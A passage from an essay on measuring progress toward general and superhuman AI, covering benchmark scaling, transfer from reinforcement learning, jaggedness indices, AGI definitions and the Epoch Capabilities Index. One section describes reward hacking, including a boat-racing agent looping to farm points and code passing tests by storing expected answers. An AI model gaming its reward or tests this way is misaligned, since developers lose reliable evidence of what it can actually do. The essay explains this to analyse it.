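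*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers related accuracy directly to computing power, without using prediction error as an intermediate step. Their formula was −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy on a benchmark and C is the computing power used in training. They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 benchmarks, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. The predictions were wrong by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst, on school maths problems.

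These results conflict less than they seem. Krajewski and colleagues used the same mixture of training text and the same ratio of text to parameters for these predictions, and ignored models that scored close to chance. Lourie and colleagues show that changing such details can change the trend. On one common-sense quiz, performance improved smoothly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that prediction error corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same. A developer who keeps the method constant can probably predict fairly well how a somewhat larger model will do on a test.

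But Krajewski and colleagues needed results on each benchmark to find its A and α, so their method can't forecast an ability that nobody has tested. An average over many tests can't replace the missing test either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the average can rise smoothly while performance on some tasks stops improving or gets worse.

### Breadth that nobody trained for

The main reply to the objection is that a system can acquire broad abilities without anybody measuring them. Human evolution is the usual example. People can learn calculus even though natural selection favoured their ancestors for leaving more surviving descendants, not for skill at calculus.

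This shows that a narrow objective can produce broad abilities, but not that it usually does. Squirrels and octopuses evolved under the same test, but humans are the only surviving species that does calculus. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that the things we find easiest, such as walking, tend to be those that mattered most for survival. So evolution supports the claims that broad abilities can appear without being scored and that the score affects which ones are strongest.

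Language models are better evidence because engineers built them and can repeat the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla only to predict text, then tested it on exam questions in 57 subjects. It answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Average human raters got 34.5% and human experts 89.8%, while guessing would get 25%. Chinchilla, which was better than Gopher at predicting text, also did better in 51 of the subjects, including sociology and international law. It did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

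Nobody had to list the 57 subjects before training or decide how much each was worth. Training covered them because people had already written about all of them, and knowing some sociology helps in predicting the next word of a sociology textbook. Predicting the next word is a narrow objective, but it covered an enormous range of material, much more than evolution's single test did. We should expect it to work less well for abilities that people rarely write down, such as judging how hard to press on a sticking door.

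*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies the same process in a system small enough to understand. A network had to predict the category of the next board in a sequence, which required computing a sum from the current board and combining it with a hidden state left over from earlier boards. The network learned to approximate the sums without being scored on them. It got them right on some inputs and wrong on others, and these errors explained some of its wrong predictions. An ability that nobody scores may therefore develop only as far as the scored task requires.

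### Do gains spread beyond what a program can check?

The counter-reply is that the largest recent gains have been in subjects where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and receive more reinforcement learning. On those three measures, reasoning models' scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as other models' scores. All three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

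The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. Models get five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools. A program can check these results too, so ease of checking isn't enough by itself to accelerate progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for these restricted conditions.

A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and examine it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. Its average on maths tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8. On other reasoning tests, including planning and medical questions, its average rose from 30.2 to 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, but that isn't the average of its four scores). Even on conversation,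 instruction-following and similar tests, it rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When they instead trained the model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems, that last average fell to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the kind of solution.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. It compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in maths, programming, law, medicine and other fields. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects that each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger version gained about 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on.

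Because the 18 models had different training recipes, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems of a single kind. The maths copy gained 3.1 points in maths and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap grew during training before levelling off. Maths training helped with programming but not with medicine, law or finance. A different starting model given the same maths training gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 elsewhere, so the loss outside maths isn't inevitable.

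The difference in starting models may explain part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Their model had only been pretrained, whereas Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions. A model that has not been trained to answer questions has more to gain from any training that involves answering them. Before its maths training, Huan and colleagues' model scored only 10% on questions about a conversation, which probably understates its knowledge.

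*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it varies both the subject and the kind of reward. It trains copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition maths and got a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another was trained on open-ended conversation and got its rewards from a reward model trained on human preferences, which was never given a correct answer. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

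| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, with an automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The maths copy improved by 24 points at programming, although it had barely practised it. It also became much better at conversation, but reached less than half the score of the copy that had trained for conversation. Using a larger number of checkable questions didn't close this gap. Another group trained a model on 46 times as many, from a wide range of subjects, and it scored only 30.3 on conversation.

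The conversation copy did almost as well at maths as the copy trained on maths with a perfect checker. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Wei's law. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning from people's preferences. So a rough score can be enough to train an ability that it doesn't directly measure.

The conversation scores may be unreliable because they come from another language model that compares pairs of answers, and that model might share some of the reward model's biases. But the conversation copy also scored higher, 77.0 to 62.8, on a separate benchmark that corrected for length and formatting.

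### Measuring an uneven profile

Researchers call such uneven ability jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. They cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score doesn't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks.

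Two tasks illustrate the method. On a maths competition, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the average. On visual puzzles, it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2% (the standard deviation is 22.8). Its jaggedness index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same tasks, and its index is 0.91, which suggests that Gemini became less jagged as it improved.

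Two tasks can't establish that, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The maths scores also had little room to rise. The competition has 15 questions, so a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The index could fall just because the visual score rose while the maths score was already near its maximum.

The cap causes a related problem for measuring general superhuman AI. If a system is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above them on another, a cap of 3 makes both count as 3, so the index is zero and the system looks perfectly smooth. The index is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for comparing strengths far above the human level. It also depends on which tasks we include and weights them equally, so the problem with Model X and Model Y remains.

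A single score for a task can also hide uneven performance within it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and notes that a small change in wording can turn a success into a failure. According to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), systematic study of jaggedness is still at an early stage. Researchers therefore have better evidence that AI ability is uneven than that the unevenness is growing or shrinking.

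### When a score comes apart from the goal

A missing score may do less harm than a misleading one. Suppose the man learning Spanish stops caring about dinner and tries only to reach 3,000 words on his app. The quickest way is to pick words that are almost the same in English, such as *hospital*, *animal* and *chocolate*. His total was a fair guide to how much he understood when he chose words because he needed them, but it stops being one when he chooses words just to raise it.

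The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. A developer picks a proxy, a score that usually goes up when the system does what the developer wants. Training then searches for behaviour that earns a high score. If some behaviour earns a high score without achieving the developer's goal, a more thorough search is more likely to find it.

In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The program instead drove in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average, without finishing the race.

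Anyone who watched the boat could see what had gone wrong, because everyone knows what it is to win a race. It is harder to notice that a reward model has come to prefer answers that merely sound wise. Yin and colleagues give a standard formula for this kind of training that includes a safeguard. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those of an earlier version, which limits how far training can chase the reward. (They set the penalty to zero in their own experiments.)

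Automatic checks are proxies too. A program that marks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, and code can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected results instead of calculating them. Wei accounts for this by requiring the check to track the real quality of a solution as closely as possible. This can be the hardest of his conditions to satisfy, because a developer can easily measure how long a check takes but may not know what it misses.

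### Blocked, slowed or reordered?

Developers can produce abilities that they don't score, as when Chinchilla improved at international law and a model trained on conversation improved at programming. So the lack of a metric for general superhuman AI doesn't by itself prevent developers from reaching it.

Whether developers can measure an ability probably affects how early AI gains it. Maths and programming have improved especially fast, and training on them helps most with tasks that need similar reasoning. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training models on algorithmic puzzles raised their results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, both of which a program can check. Conversation also improved in Yin and colleagues' study, but much less than with a reward designed for it.

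It is less certain whether abilities that are hard to check will arrive much later. Developers have concentrated on maths and programming partly because these are easy to check, so if other abilities lag, it is difficult to tell how much is due to the lack of a checker and how much to less effort. How hard work is to check can also change as systems improve. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models from a three-year period the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, but measuring partial progress showed a predictable trend. This is only one task, but it suggests that some work looks impossible to check mainly because nobody has yet come close to doing it.

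Developers also need measurements to find out what their training has produced. Hoffmann and colleagues could train Chinchilla without a sociology test, but they needed one to discover that it had improved at sociology. Without a good test of judgement, developers might train a system with better judgement than any human has and not know that they had reached part of their goal.

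## Can a list of human abilities serve as the yardstick?

To find out whether a system has better judgement than people, a developer needs a test of judgement, and a similar test for every other ability that counts. Psychologists have written and compared such tests for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly argued about general intelligence without using that work. Two groups have recently used it to supply the list of abilities that, according to step 2 of the objection, nobody agrees on.

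### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The evidence for the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a group of people take several tests. Those who define words well usually do well on history questions too, and those who quickly cross out every *e* on a page are usually quick at matching symbols. But how well someone defines words is a much weaker predictor of how fast they cross out letters. A psychologist would conclude that the tests measure at least two abilities, knowledge and speed. Carroll applied this method to more than 460 data sets in a 1993 book.

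The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out the rule behind a series. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Carroll put a single general factor at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Horn, after whom the theory is also named, rejected the idea that a single general factor underlies all the abilities.

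### From ten domains to a percentage

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors adapted the theory to machines. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems against this definition from 0% to 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues give ten domains 10% each and split each domain's share among narrower abilities. They divide general knowledge into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. For reasoning, they assign 4% to induction, 2% each to deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and 1% each to planning and adaptation.

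They describe tasks rather than setting a fixed exam. An evaluator might ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or ask for as many uses of a pencil as possible. For adaptation, they suggest the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. Evaluators can use whatever tests are best at the time and judge the results themselves. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the questions, but two evaluators could give the same system different scores.

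The published scores, in percentage points out of 10 for each domain, are as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
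| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping information from recent experience, such as the name of someone the system met yesterday. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge fluently and without making things up. GPT-5 got 4 points for retrieval, all for fluency and none for avoiding making things up.

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so there are no official scores for newer ones. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought long-term storage needed a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident.

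### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A system that scored 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would average 90%, yet it would forget every colleague and every instruction from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example and therefore recommend publishing a system's whole profile as well as its total.

The 90% is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the lowest score.

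| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in nine domains, 0 in the tenth | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in nine domains, 1 in the tenth | 90.1 | 63.1 | 1 |
| 100 in nine domains, 50 in the tenth | 95 | 93.3 | 50 |
| 90 in all ten domains | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths compensate for severe weaknesses. He uses a family of averages that includes all three rules:

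M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The first version of the scores gave GPT-5 one point more.)

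Fourati's method doesn't require choosing a single p, but the range from −1 to 1 is also a choice. Zeros cause another problem. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny constant to keep the formula from breaking down. A constant a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. He also points out that the best GPT-5 result he cites on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, was about 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because a test's designers decide how hard to make it, and GPT-5 might have scored nearer 58% on easier puzzles.

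The minimum score across domains is the measure that fits "exceeds humans in all attributes". Suppose scores can go above 100, with 100 as the human level. A system that scores 200 in nine domains and 50 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 185 and a geometric mean of 174, but people are still better in the tenth domain. Its minimum is 50. The minimum is above 100 only when the system beats people in every domain, so requiring a minimum above 100 is the same as requiring dominance.

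But the minimum is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of 0, although GPT-5 is better in seven domains and worse in none. It makes more sense to use the minimum to decide whether a system has reached the goal, and the full profile to track its progress. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar scheme, in which a system reaches a level only if its worst result on any set of tests, in every family of abilities, passes that level's threshold.

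All three rules agree at the top of a scale that stops at 100, because the mean can be 100 only if every score is 100. A standard of 100% therefore requires success in every domain. A lower standard can allow a large gap in one domain. For example, Khoja's threshold of 95% would admit a system with full marks in nine domains and barely more than half marks in the tenth.

### Levels of performance and generality

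*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's scheme of AGI levels. The scheme grades performance (how well a system does tasks) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does well), rather than producing a percentage. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a general system at Level 2 matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile, Level 4 the 99th, and Level 5, "Superhuman", requires outperforming all humans.

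Because the two grades are separate, a program can be superhuman without being general. The version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish at Level 5 among narrow systems. Level 5 for general systems is labelled "Artificial Superintelligence", and no system has reached it.

That level comes closer to general superhuman AI than any other in these schemes. But its definition doesn't specify by how much a system must outperform people, so a system that just beat the best human at each task would be on the same level as one that was far ahead. It also requires only a wide range of tasks, and Morris and her colleagues didn't provide a list to draw them from. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for allowing only two degrees of generality,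 narrow and general, and proposed five, based on how many kinds of tasks a system has mastered.

It is also hard to tell a system's strengths from its level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Level 2, and points out that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of them. People who wait for Level 5 before worrying about superhuman abilities would therefore miss many that appear earlier.

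### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, supply much of what the levels left open. Their framework also comes from Google DeepMind, and Morris and Legg are among its co-authors. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movements
- attention
- learning
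- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

An evaluator would test a system on tasks that its developers haven't seen and that an independent party has checked. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of the ten faculties, the evaluator would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms, and publish the results as a profile without combining them into a total score.

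The main change from the levels is that Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school, whereas the levels use skilled adults. This makes the standard easier to meet in specialised subjects, since outperforming 99% of these adults at understanding contracts is easier than outperforming 99% of lawyers. In another way the standard is harder than it sounds, because most people would probably fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. They are related, so the true proportion is higher.

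Burnell and colleagues also consider systems that outperform 99% of the sample in every faculty, and mention a stronger test that requires matching or beating the best person in the sample. They warn that the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 ordinary adults is also unlikely to include a chess grandmaster or a leading topologist, so beating everyone in it in every faculty would not show that a system beats all humans. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a very representative sample would miss part of the human range.

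So far the framework is a plan. Burnell and colleagues publish profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly released the framework, their *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) also announced a hackathon to build tests for it.

Both lists have ten items and draw on research into human abilities, but they differ in what they include and how they divide it.

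| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten domains | Not a faculty, but evaluators should measure it throughout |
| Social understanding | Divided among knowledge, reasoning and vision | One of the ten faculties |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own | One of the ten faculties |
| Mathematics | One of the ten domains | No faculty of its own |
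| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation |
| Touch | Left out | Mentioned as possibly useful, but without any detail |

Hendrycks's and Burnell's lists differ in content, not just in how they divide the same abilities, so a system could beat people at everything on one list without beating them at everything on the other. It could pass all of Hendrycks's tests and be unable to control a robot arm, or do well in all ten of Burnell's faculties and be very slow.

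Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly argues that Hendrycks's score, DeepMind's levels and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. He examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. He found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance. The claim failed under the definition based on psychological testing because current AI is weak in areas such as long-term memory.

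### Do human abilities describe machines?

The broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory summarise how people's scores vary together, but machines' scores may not vary the same way. People can't build up knowledge without being able to store new information, but GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for long-term storage, because it acquired its knowledge in training and doesn't keep learning afterwards. Its speed results are just as unlike a person's, with full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and nothing on the other seven tests, which include reaction time and comparing images.

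Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so we must look to them to see what it includes. Burnell and colleagues add that their own framework is for assessing what a system can do, not how it does it. They admit that some human faculties may not be relevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities that don't fit the list. For example, some systems already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They call the framework a starting point that later versions will extend.

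This is a good reply if the list only has to record what humans can do. Anyone who claims that a machine exceeds humans has to compare it with humans, even if, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, human performance isn't the natural reference point for AI progress. We can make that comparison when the machine's abilities don't form the same groups as ours, just as we can say that a lorry carries more than a horse although it has no legs.

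The difficulty is that, as Mitchell argued about the bar exam, a machine may pass a test but lack the related abilities a person would have. An evaluator therefore has to test a larger number of narrow abilities directly, and a machine is less likely to outperform humans on every one of them.

### Missing abilities

The theory's own list is longer than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. It has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements, and physical coordination.

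Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That distinction is reasonable, but they apply it inconsistently. They test whether a system can hear which of two notes is higher, which requires some kind of sensor, and 3% of the score depends on whether its synthesised voice sounds natural and keeps up with a conversation. It is hard to see why a good voice should count as part of the mind if a good sense of touch doesn't.

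Other abilities are missing because they are hard to test. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that, for this reason, a system could score 100% and still not be an AGI. He gives organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom as one example of what current AI does badly, since it takes weeks of planning, remembering, chasing people and noticing when something has gone wrong. Burnell and colleagues don't include creativity as a faculty because judgements of quality are highly subjective, but they do test abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

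A longer list could cover smell and touch, since tests of these already exist for people. But adding items wouldn't show that the list was complete, and people keep learning new skills. Even a short list can disprove the claim that a machine exceeds people at everything, if the machine fails on one item that clearly matters. Confirming the claim would require a complete list.

The evaluator must also decide what help a system may have. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength hides a weakness, such as keeping months of notes in a model's working memory because it can't store anything permanently. They think this is inefficient and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and would give the people in the comparison the same tools. So a system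 that had no lasting memory but kept excellent written records might fail Hendrycks's test of long-term storage and do well on Burnell's test of memory. Burnell and colleagues recognise this problem, and note that a system that looks up historical events on the internet is showing its ability to search rather than its memory.

### Weights and caps

Hendrycks and colleagues weight all domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If we count knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics three times as heavily as the other domains, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 72%. If we do the same for the three memory domains instead, it falls to 46%. Weighting the domains equally also leads to odd weights within them. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

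The weights matter less than this suggests. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. A score of 100% also means the same thing under any weights, as long as every domain has some weight. The claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI does depend on the weights, and it doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done.

The cap is a more serious problem for general superhuman AI. Khoja and Hiscott write that language models know far more than any human, but GPT-5 can't get more than 10 points for knowledge. GPT-5 also reads much faster than people do, but gets the same 1 point for reading speed as an adult-level reader. Once a system reaches 100%, the scale can't measure further improvement. In fairness, Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define human-level AI. They list superintelligence as a separate concept, with Bostrom's definition, and offer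 no test for it.

Simply removing the caps would make the average a less useful measure, because a very high score in one domain could offset low scores in the others. A system that scored 1,000% in knowledge and 0% in the other nine domains would average 100%, the same as the well-educated adult. Higher caps therefore only make sense with a rule that compares the system with people in each domain separately.

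*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system at its superintelligence level to outperform groups of experts in every family of tasks, by a margin of, for example, two standard errors. This rule can show that the system is ahead, but not that it is far ahead, because the standard error, a measure of how much an average might be off by chance, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the system's lead over the experts varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average lead of 1 point is enough with 100 tasks, and 0.1 points is enough with 10,000.

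Todd describes a definition from AI Futures, a forecasting group, that does specify the size of the lead. The AI must outperform the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional scores 50 on some test and the best human 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140. An exam with 100 marks couldn't measure that lead, so somebody would have to write harder questions and know how to mark the answers.

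## Do benchmarks and combined indices show one quantity rising?

Scores on very different tests tend to rise together, which suggests that something general is improving. We may be able to track that without a complete list of abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that between 2020 and 2025 the best scores rose on tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and advanced science.

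A single benchmark can't show a long rise because it eventually saturates, when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker systems. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on a very hard maths test, although GPT-2 was much better. To compare models released years apart, we have to combine results from several benchmarks.

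### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to do this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The idea resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale and predicts each score with a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

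The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the model's capability, which is the number that Epoch AI publishes.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.966, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. WeirdML is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% there. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

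A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the existing scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The gaps don't matter much as long as enough models have scores on more than one benchmark. If models that get 90% on one benchmark get about 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the program can still place a new model that has a score on the second but not the first.

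The scores show only how the models compare with each other. We could add 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty and predict the same results. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and its *FAQ* notes that there is no maximum.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
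| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 (169 under a newer method) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 (newer method) |

Epoch AI changed its statistical method in the autumn of 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so we can still compare the rows of the table. With the slope for ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of about 2% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra.

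Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. It also dates a 90% speed-up in progress to April 2024. Ho and colleagues had found much the same, but when they tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only alongside other evidence.

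The index supports the reply because one number per model predicts its scores on many different benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. If abilities rose and fell independently, a single number could not predict the scores nearly as well.

### What the single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. When they wrote, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They also mention an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second dimension in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and maths. Together with general capability, it explained most of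 the variation in scores.

The second dimension also affects the ranking at the top. Lee calculated separate indices for math and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. (Epoch AI's pages differ by a point on Astra's score before the change of method.) The overall lead therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives its subject twice the weight, although no question has changed. We had the same problem when we divided memory into four parts.

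The distances between models are also less certain than their order, because they depend on the assumption that scores follow this particular S-shaped curve. If we stretched the top of the scale and redrew the curves to match, the predicted scores and the ranking of models would stay the same, but a steady rise would look like an accelerating one.

Perfect scores are also a problem, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore counts 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) draws attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability of about 178, and 99% to about 167, so counting 100% as 99% instead could lower a model's estimated capability by about 11 points, though its other scores would reduce the effect. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with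 fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. An AI that scored above 90% on almost every test would therefore have no index score until somebody wrote harder tests.

More importantly for general superhuman AI, the index only ranks models against one another. GPT-5's score of 150 is a convention, and no point on the scale marks human performance. To add one, someone would have to choose which people to test and get them to take the tests.

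### A general factor in machines

Several groups have applied factor analysis to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and others, argued that there were finally enough capable models to make this worthwhile. It analysed 29 models' results on the HELM collection of tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest factor in this analysis was comprehension, which accounted for 33% of the variation that the tests shared. It was moderately correlated with the other two factors, reasoning and language modelling.

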